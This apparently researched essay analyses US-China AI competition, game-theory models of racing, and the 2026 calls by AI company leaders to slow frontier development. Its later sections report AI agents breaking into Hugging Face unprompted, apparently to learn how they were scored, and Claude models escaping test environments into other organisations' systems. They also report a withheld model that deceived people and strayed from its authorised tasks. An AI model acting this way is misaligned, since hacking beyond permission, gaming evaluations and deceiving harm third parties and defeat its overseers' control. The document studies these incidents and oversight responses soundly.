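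Evidence that the controls led to open release is weaker. A chip shortage may encourage it, because a company that can't serve the whole world can still win users abroad by letting them run its model on their own machines. But a shortage clearly doesn't determine the choice. Meta, which could buy all the chips it wanted, released its Llama models the same way in 2023. Alibaba has published many models but kept its largest one closed in 2025, although it faced the same controls as DeepSeek. Liang described openness as a matter of culture and a way to attract talented people.

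### Is there a race, and towards what?

In a *race*, each party speeds up or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. Two countries can both invest heavily in AI without racing, just as both can build hospitals. Rejecting calls to slow down in September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," but he didn't say what winning would mean. It could mean achieving any of at least three goals, which the two governments do not pursue equally.

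Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will overpower everyone else. On this view, the leader's advantage will keep growing as its AI repeatedly improves itself. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as drone swarms or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces, and can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

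Whether months would be decisive depends on the kind of growth. Suppose that capability doubles every six months in both countries and that China is three months behind. China then always has about 71% of American capability. The absolute gap grows, but the ratio never changes. Now suppose instead that better AI speeds up research so much that growth itself accelerates towards some date T, with capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in months. The ratio between the leader and a follower three months behind is then

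> 1 + 3 / (T − t)

A year before T, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. Three months before T it is twice as capable, and one month before, four times. So the doctrine requires that growth accelerates, that the leader can turn capability into usable weapons before the follower catches up, and that the leader stays in control of its AI. Chip shortages, energy shortages and slow experiments would hold back such growth.

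American companies are openly pursuing superintelligence, and so are some Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called general AI the company's primary objective. It is less clear that the Chinese state shares this aim. When Xi Jinping addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, he stressed applications and self-reliance, and named chips and basic software as the technologies to master. That emphasis fits AI Plus and Rhodes's account of China's priorities.

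In November 2026 the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. So party theorists now treat superintelligence as a real possibility. A government that believes this could decide to restrain AI or to try to build superintelligence first, and the essay alone is not enough to tell which Beijing will choose.

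China spends less on computing than the United States, but this doesn't show whether its government wants superintelligence. The government may not want it, or may want it badly but be unable to get the chips.

The two governments are also competing over AI adoption, China through its AI Plus initiative and the United States by promoting American AI abroad. But a Chinese factory that uses AI well does not stop an American one from doing the same. Companies can still lose foreign customers to each other, and a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind economically. These risks give governments a reason to hurry but little reason to skimp on safety, since unreliable systems put buyers off.

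A race is most likely in military uses of AI, where one side's gain can be the other's loss. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might change the way states fight wars, and urged states not to seek military dominance through it. American officials worry about Chinese drones and cyberattacks. At least one case fits the strict definition of a race. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Still, the two governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

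### The race as an argument against rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the argument that the race rules out strict safety rules "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state laws might "undermine" national security. The argument is older than ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

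Abiri finds something similar in Beijing. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before launching any service and held them to an unrealistic standard of truth. The final rules dropped both requirements, which would have slowed companies down. They kept security assessments and the demand that AI respect "core socialist values", both of which protect the government's political control.

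His main argument is that the sacrifice would not be worthwhile even if national security were all that mattered. He notes that speed may not bring a lasting lead, since the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also thinks clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, rather than slow them down. And being ahead may not make a country safer, because a powerful system without safeguards is also useful to terrorists, hostile states and anyone else who gets hold of it.

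The point about security is the strongest of the three. The one about lasting leads is weaker, because a country can stay ahead for years even if rivals match each of its models within months, provided it keeps producing new ones. American companies have roughly done this. Much of Abiri's evidence on the burden of rules comes from environmental regulation, and AI rules vary a great deal. Publishing a safety plan takes a company almost no time. A two-week test before release would use up about 15% of a three-month lead if no other work could continue during the test.

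Abiri quotes what people said, but it is harder to know whether the argument changed their votes. Cruz might well oppose European-style regulation even if China did not exist. Fear of China has also produced regulation. Officials cite the race to justify the chip controls, which are among the strictest rules any government has placed on the AI industry. So the argument seems to discourage rules that bind a country's own companies and encourage rules that hurt its rival.

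### What would a lead buy?

US officials and several AI executives think a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, that it would pose "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI in ways that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects kept control, he thinks China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants democracies to slow AI development by no more than their lead over China.

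In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. One country can have the best mathematical model while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. He asks which ability a country leads in, by how much and for how long, whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, and whether the other side has a defence against it. To field drones, a country must also mine minerals, build factories and train soldiers, and a lead in AI does not guarantee that it can do any of these.

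Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei fears that AI may escape human control, yet he assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Bauschard adds that a large American lead might provoke a war. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to general AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before it was too late.

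Amodei's side has its best answer in cybersecurity, where being ahead brings a specific advantage. A model that finds serious flaws in widely used software lets its owner attack systems that nobody has repaired. In April 2026 Anthropic first made Mythos available for defensive work, so that organisations could find and fix flaws before others had a similar tool. If Chinese and open-weight models are six months behind in this area, defenders have about that long to make repairs. If a Chinese company had built such a model first and kept it secret, American organisations would have had no warning.

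This shows that a lead of a few months can matter in cyber defence, if the time is used to repair software. It gives much less support to racing towards superintelligence, because a country would gain little from winning if it could not control what it had built. Amodei also contradicts himself less than Bauschard suggests. Someone who is unsure whether AI will obey its owners can worry about both possibilities, though the more likely loss of control is, the less there is to gain from arriving first.

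### Countries in neither camp

Most countries build no frontier models and have to choose whose to use. The US government has pressed its allies to regulate AI lightly, and at a Paris summit in 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned them against partnering with authoritarian regimes. China offers cheaper models, many of which anyone can download. Washington can shut off an American model at short notice, as the June 2026 ban showed. Neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but Beijing could stop the next version from leaving China.

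Running a downloaded model also takes chips, and American companies still design the best ones, which are subject to US export rules. In November 2025 the US government allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. Such countries have a good deal of control over how they use AI but little influence on what the United States and China build or how fast.

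## Can competition force a choice that no competitor wants?

The United States, China and the leading AI companies have far more influence on AI than countries that build no frontier models, but even they may be unable to get the pace of development they want. Competitors can each act sensibly and still end up with a result that all of them dislike. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two ways this can happen.

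### Two games

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each race or pace. Racing means building as fast as possible, and pacing means holding back so that safety work can keep up. The tables below use invented numbers. The first number in each cell is how much A values the result, and the second is how much B values it.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by racing whatever the other does.

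| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had paced. Both racing is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing course alone. A promise to pace would not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

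A *stag hunt* can differ by a single number. In the next table, racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A now prefers to pace too, so joint pacing is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because a developer that paces alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, A should pace if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

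Escaping the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A fine of 3 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did, while a fine of 1.5 would turn the game into a stag hunt, in which pacing is the better choice only if the rival also paces. The developers would then need good evidence about each other's plans, but no further fine.

### Are companies and states in a stag hunt?

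In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe two games in AI, an inner one between companies and an outer one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending it would remove the companies' best excuse.

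Landemore and Tang believe that both games are stag hunts, because a shared slowdown is worth more to each player than a temporary lead "that might ruin everyone, the leader included". If they are right, the players could slow down without a world authority to punish racers, provided they could verify each other's conduct and had a witness they all trusted. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies could reassure a rival government, and want a citizens' assembly to help.

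Whether this would work depends on how much a lead is worth and how dangerous racing is. Suppose the market for advanced AI is worth 10, and two developers split it equally, without risk, if both pace. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If a lone racer would win 6 of the 10, racing alone is worth 6 × (1 − p). At a 10% risk that is 5.4, more than the 5 each gets from both pacing, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 20% risk it is 4.8, less than 5, so they are in a stag hunt. But if a lone racer would win the whole market, they are in a prisoner's dilemma unless the risk is at least 50%.

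People who believe that the winner takes everything will therefore race despite a very high risk, even if they can verify that their rivals are pacing. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he believes this. Competitors may also disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks the risk is 5% will race, and one that thinks it is 40% will then do better by racing too. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Altman may accept more risk than Amodei would, but he has also endorsed pacing, so the remark does not show that he would race alone.

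*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its formal model, players race however large the catastrophe might be, because they share it whoever causes it, and so it cancels out of their calculations. The risk also cancels out in the example above when a developer expects its rival to race. The developer compares 5 × (1 − p) from racing with 4 × (1 − p) from pacing, so racing is better at any risk below 100%. But if the developer expects its rival to pace, the risk does not cancel out, because its own choice then decides whether there is any danger.

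Real companies can also watch each other and adjust their speed in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that do this while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, firms that start out even cannot sustain pacing. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable. When it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

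In the low-risk case, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would race even if they could sign a binding contract. This means the case is not a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else might still lose, because the model includes only the damage to the firms' own profits. Whenever both firms would earn more by pacing together, they can sustain it if each promptly sees what the other is doing, for example by threatening to race after any breach.

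Secrecy can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. At moderate risk, a firm that can hide a new model for long enough may gain more from its head start than it loses when its rival finds out and starts racing. This is a practical problem because the leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh's results support Landemore and Tang on the value of verification, but only where the danger is great enough for the firms to want a slowdown. Even then, firms can keep racing because each expects the other to. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off, which is enough to make it race.

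### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier, simpler model in which information has the opposite effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

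*Enmity*, e, measures how much a team minds losing. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, so at an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, where μ is also 1 and neither team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5, and their capabilities turn out to be 0.7 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, so the first team wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the second team had chosen 0.3, it would have scored 0.3 and won, but with a 70% chance of disaster. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes victory more dangerous. With n teams, these effects balance at

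> s = μ / (e × n)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. For these two teams s is 0.5, so neither gains by changing it. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the danger disappears.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
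| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When every team knows every capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

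In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to reality, because AI companies release new models every few months. An inspector could also report whether a company was keeping its promises without revealing how close it was to its rivals.

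Other work has built on the same ideas. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to give away much of any extraordinary profits, so they have less to gain by cutting safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, those officials would have an enmity close to 1.

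*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might achieve. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule limiting the share of computing that each company uses for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These numbers are much less reliable than they look, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that his companies would race at that speed.

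The model is more useful for comparing the causes of the race. Companies race partly to win the market and partly because each ignores the harm its speed could do to the others. Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the market, or 44% if he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If every company published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead.

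### Competition as selection

In these models, somebody decides to race, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) describes how competition could settle the outcome without anyone intending it. Societies and firms try different technologies for many reasons. Those that gain wealth or military strength from them grow or conquer others, while the rest decline unless they copy the successful ones. Over time, the technologies that remain are mostly those that helped their users compete, whether or not people like living with them.

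Dafoe thinks this holds best across many groups and long periods, and where economic or military competition is strong. On smaller scales, he accepts that people's choices and interests can shape a technology. Japan's history illustrates both. For more than two centuries its rulers kept the country largely closed and had little need for better guns. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade, and within twenty years Japan had a new government, a conscript army and a railway.

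There is also statistical evidence for the influence of rivalry. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that, over about two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states. They argue that leaders speed up adoption to avoid attack or coercion. But they measured how fast countries adopted technologies that mostly came from abroad, which is weak evidence about which technologies people invent.

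On Dafoe's account, useful AI is likely to spread widely over a century. The account is much less reliable for predicting what two governments and a handful of companies will build by 2030. Competitive selection also favours only technologies that help their users compete. An AI system that escapes control would not help them, but competitors would learn this too late if the first such failure were a catastrophe.

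### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the others' ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

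*Competitive dynamics*, meaning a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tying for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts saw a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate fell to about 7%. So the experts thought people could influence the race, though they were not asked which safeguards would work.

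The percentages are rough. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is less than a seventh of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026. The experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

### A race to the top

Competition could also make AI safer. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy its practices to win them back. He also expects rivals to adopt safety methods that the careful company publishes. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges that a careful company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

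There are signs of such copying. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards for stronger models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to act. Landemore and Tang report that when Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge within hours. He was clearly responding to Anthropic, but the promise had not yet required much sacrifice from anyone.

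Competition rewards safety only if somebody notices when it is missing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share a market in proportion to their speed, but lose everything if customers discover that they ignored safety. Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful rival. It wins two-thirds of the market unless customers find out, but would win only half if it were careful too. Carelessness is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is at least 25%, and that threshold is higher if precautions cost money.

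A bank will soon notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but it cannot easily tell whether the same model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Competition for customers should therefore improve reliability more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Some customers also want fewer limits. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other companies accepted them. Anthropic itself warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (quoted in Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Even the main advocate of a race to the top will not rule out deploying such models, though the warning does not prove carelessness.

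### Technologies that rivals restrained

Rivals have sometimes held back. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a 1972 treaty banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling them. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

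Giving up biological weapons made sense for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, so the American decision seems to fit neither of the two games. Germs were unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Neither reason applies to AI, which armies already find useful and companies can sell. The Soviet programme is a closer parallel. The same laboratories could serve medicine or war, just as the same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model, so a promise without inspections gave little assurance.

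Human cloning is a weaker precedent. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades later. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly reported a birth. But a country that allowed it would gain almost nothing. The method often fails, few people want to use it, and a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. Cloning shows that moral objections can hold when countries have little to gain, but they stand to gain enormously from AI.

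The most useful comparison is with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because companies profited from them. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years but came to support international limits, which would bind its competitors too. Production of ozone-depleting chemicals has since fallen by about 99%.

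Assurance that others would comply was only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol worked. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

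Frontier AI resembles this case in some ways. It has few producers, and they depend on specialised chips and on data centres too large to hide easily. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would need access to the computers to learn how they were being used. The two cases differ most in their substitutes. DuPont could sell other refrigerants, and its customers kept their refrigerators. AI companies could sell less powerful systems, but no substitute would give a government the military lead it hopes to get from superintelligence.

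## What happened when the heads of AI companies asked to slow down in 2026?

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly said that frontier AI should develop more slowly. Few people have more influence over which models these companies train and when they release them, so the next three months were close to an experiment on whether such leaders can change the pace of development.

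### What prompted it

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

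Other companies had similar but less serious incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed an incident.

Also in July, employees of the AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of AI development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures that month. The total later passed 1,300. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no company had solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, well enough to keep going at full speed.

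On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that people at the company really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Mok (2026) points out in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that such percentages are personal estimates and mostly harden the opinions people already hold.

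### Amodei's plan and the replies

On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was his worry, after the July attack, that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei did not mention Coxon in either reason, so Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of the essay more than its content.

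Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
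3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Coordination between companies was harder because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. A pact to delay new models could look like a cartel, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the levels of ambition he described for global coordination. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

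Amodei wanted companies to slow down, but not to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models then were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he wanted that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is possible only if rivals slow down too.

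Within an hour Musk wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Mok thought the replies looked almost coordinated.

The responses to Amodei's plan committed the companies to very little. Musk offered three words of support, and Hassabis pointed to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. That is true of running tests and admitting evaluators,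 but a joint limit on speed is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs legal protection.

### Trump's refusal

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September. Three days later, reporters at his resort in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted it to stay ahead. By Stanciuc's account, he conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the debate on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

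The second reason does not depend on China, since a president who thinks the dangers are imaginary would refuse to slow down even if no other country could build AI. His refusal is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of international rivalry than his talk of winning suggests.

A week later, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the July attack. He added that AI companies, which had asked the government to help them slow down, could slow their research whenever they liked. Rhodes had described much the same exchange of excuses.

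### The dialogue with China

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each government warn the other about serious AI incidents. The two did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

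Xi Jinping was in Washington later that week, and at the end of his visit both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ slightly. In its statement, the U.S. government uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for all AI and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government uses "AI" and gives the date as "in November 2026".

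Neither government explained what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what officials still had to agree on: what makes a risk "major", which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Without such rules, each government could decide for itself whether something like the July attack warranted a call. As of 17 November, the governments had still not publicly indicated who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

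Bessent had higher hopes for the November meeting of Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. In a speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents met for an hour on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is uncertain because, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". Under either wording, the agreement does not address the pace of AI development.

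It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent's account of the summit, as AsiaOne reports it, mentions no separate session on AI. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the exchange as planned for that month. Gilad Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", wrote the article and wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it.

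Meanwhile, the competition continued. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again to cover chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

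### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who still ran Nvidia at the time.

The accord calls for four layers of checks at companies that develop frontier models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they stay aligned, both in training and in use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

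The accord has no legal force, though its text allows that laws may eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

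The accord included one of Amodei's ideas, outside evaluation, and extended that commitment to companies that had not yet made it, such as Meta. The checks might slow a company down indirectly if they found a fault that took months to fix. But the four layers set no limit on speed, and a company that ignored its evaluators would be breaking a promise to the president rather than a law.

### What the companies did

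The day before the signing, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

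Holding back the model was a sacrifice, because it was finished and customers would have paid for it. But OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was probably only weeks. Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, since the company can keep using its best models internally. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

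OpenAI's record before September was worse. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to let AI work for longer and with less supervision.

OpenAI also kept its promise not to list its shares in 2026. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu cites reports that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic, which had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", went ahead with its record share sale in November.

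Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

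### Can the industry restrain itself while it profits?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, answered Amodei's essay within a week. In Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

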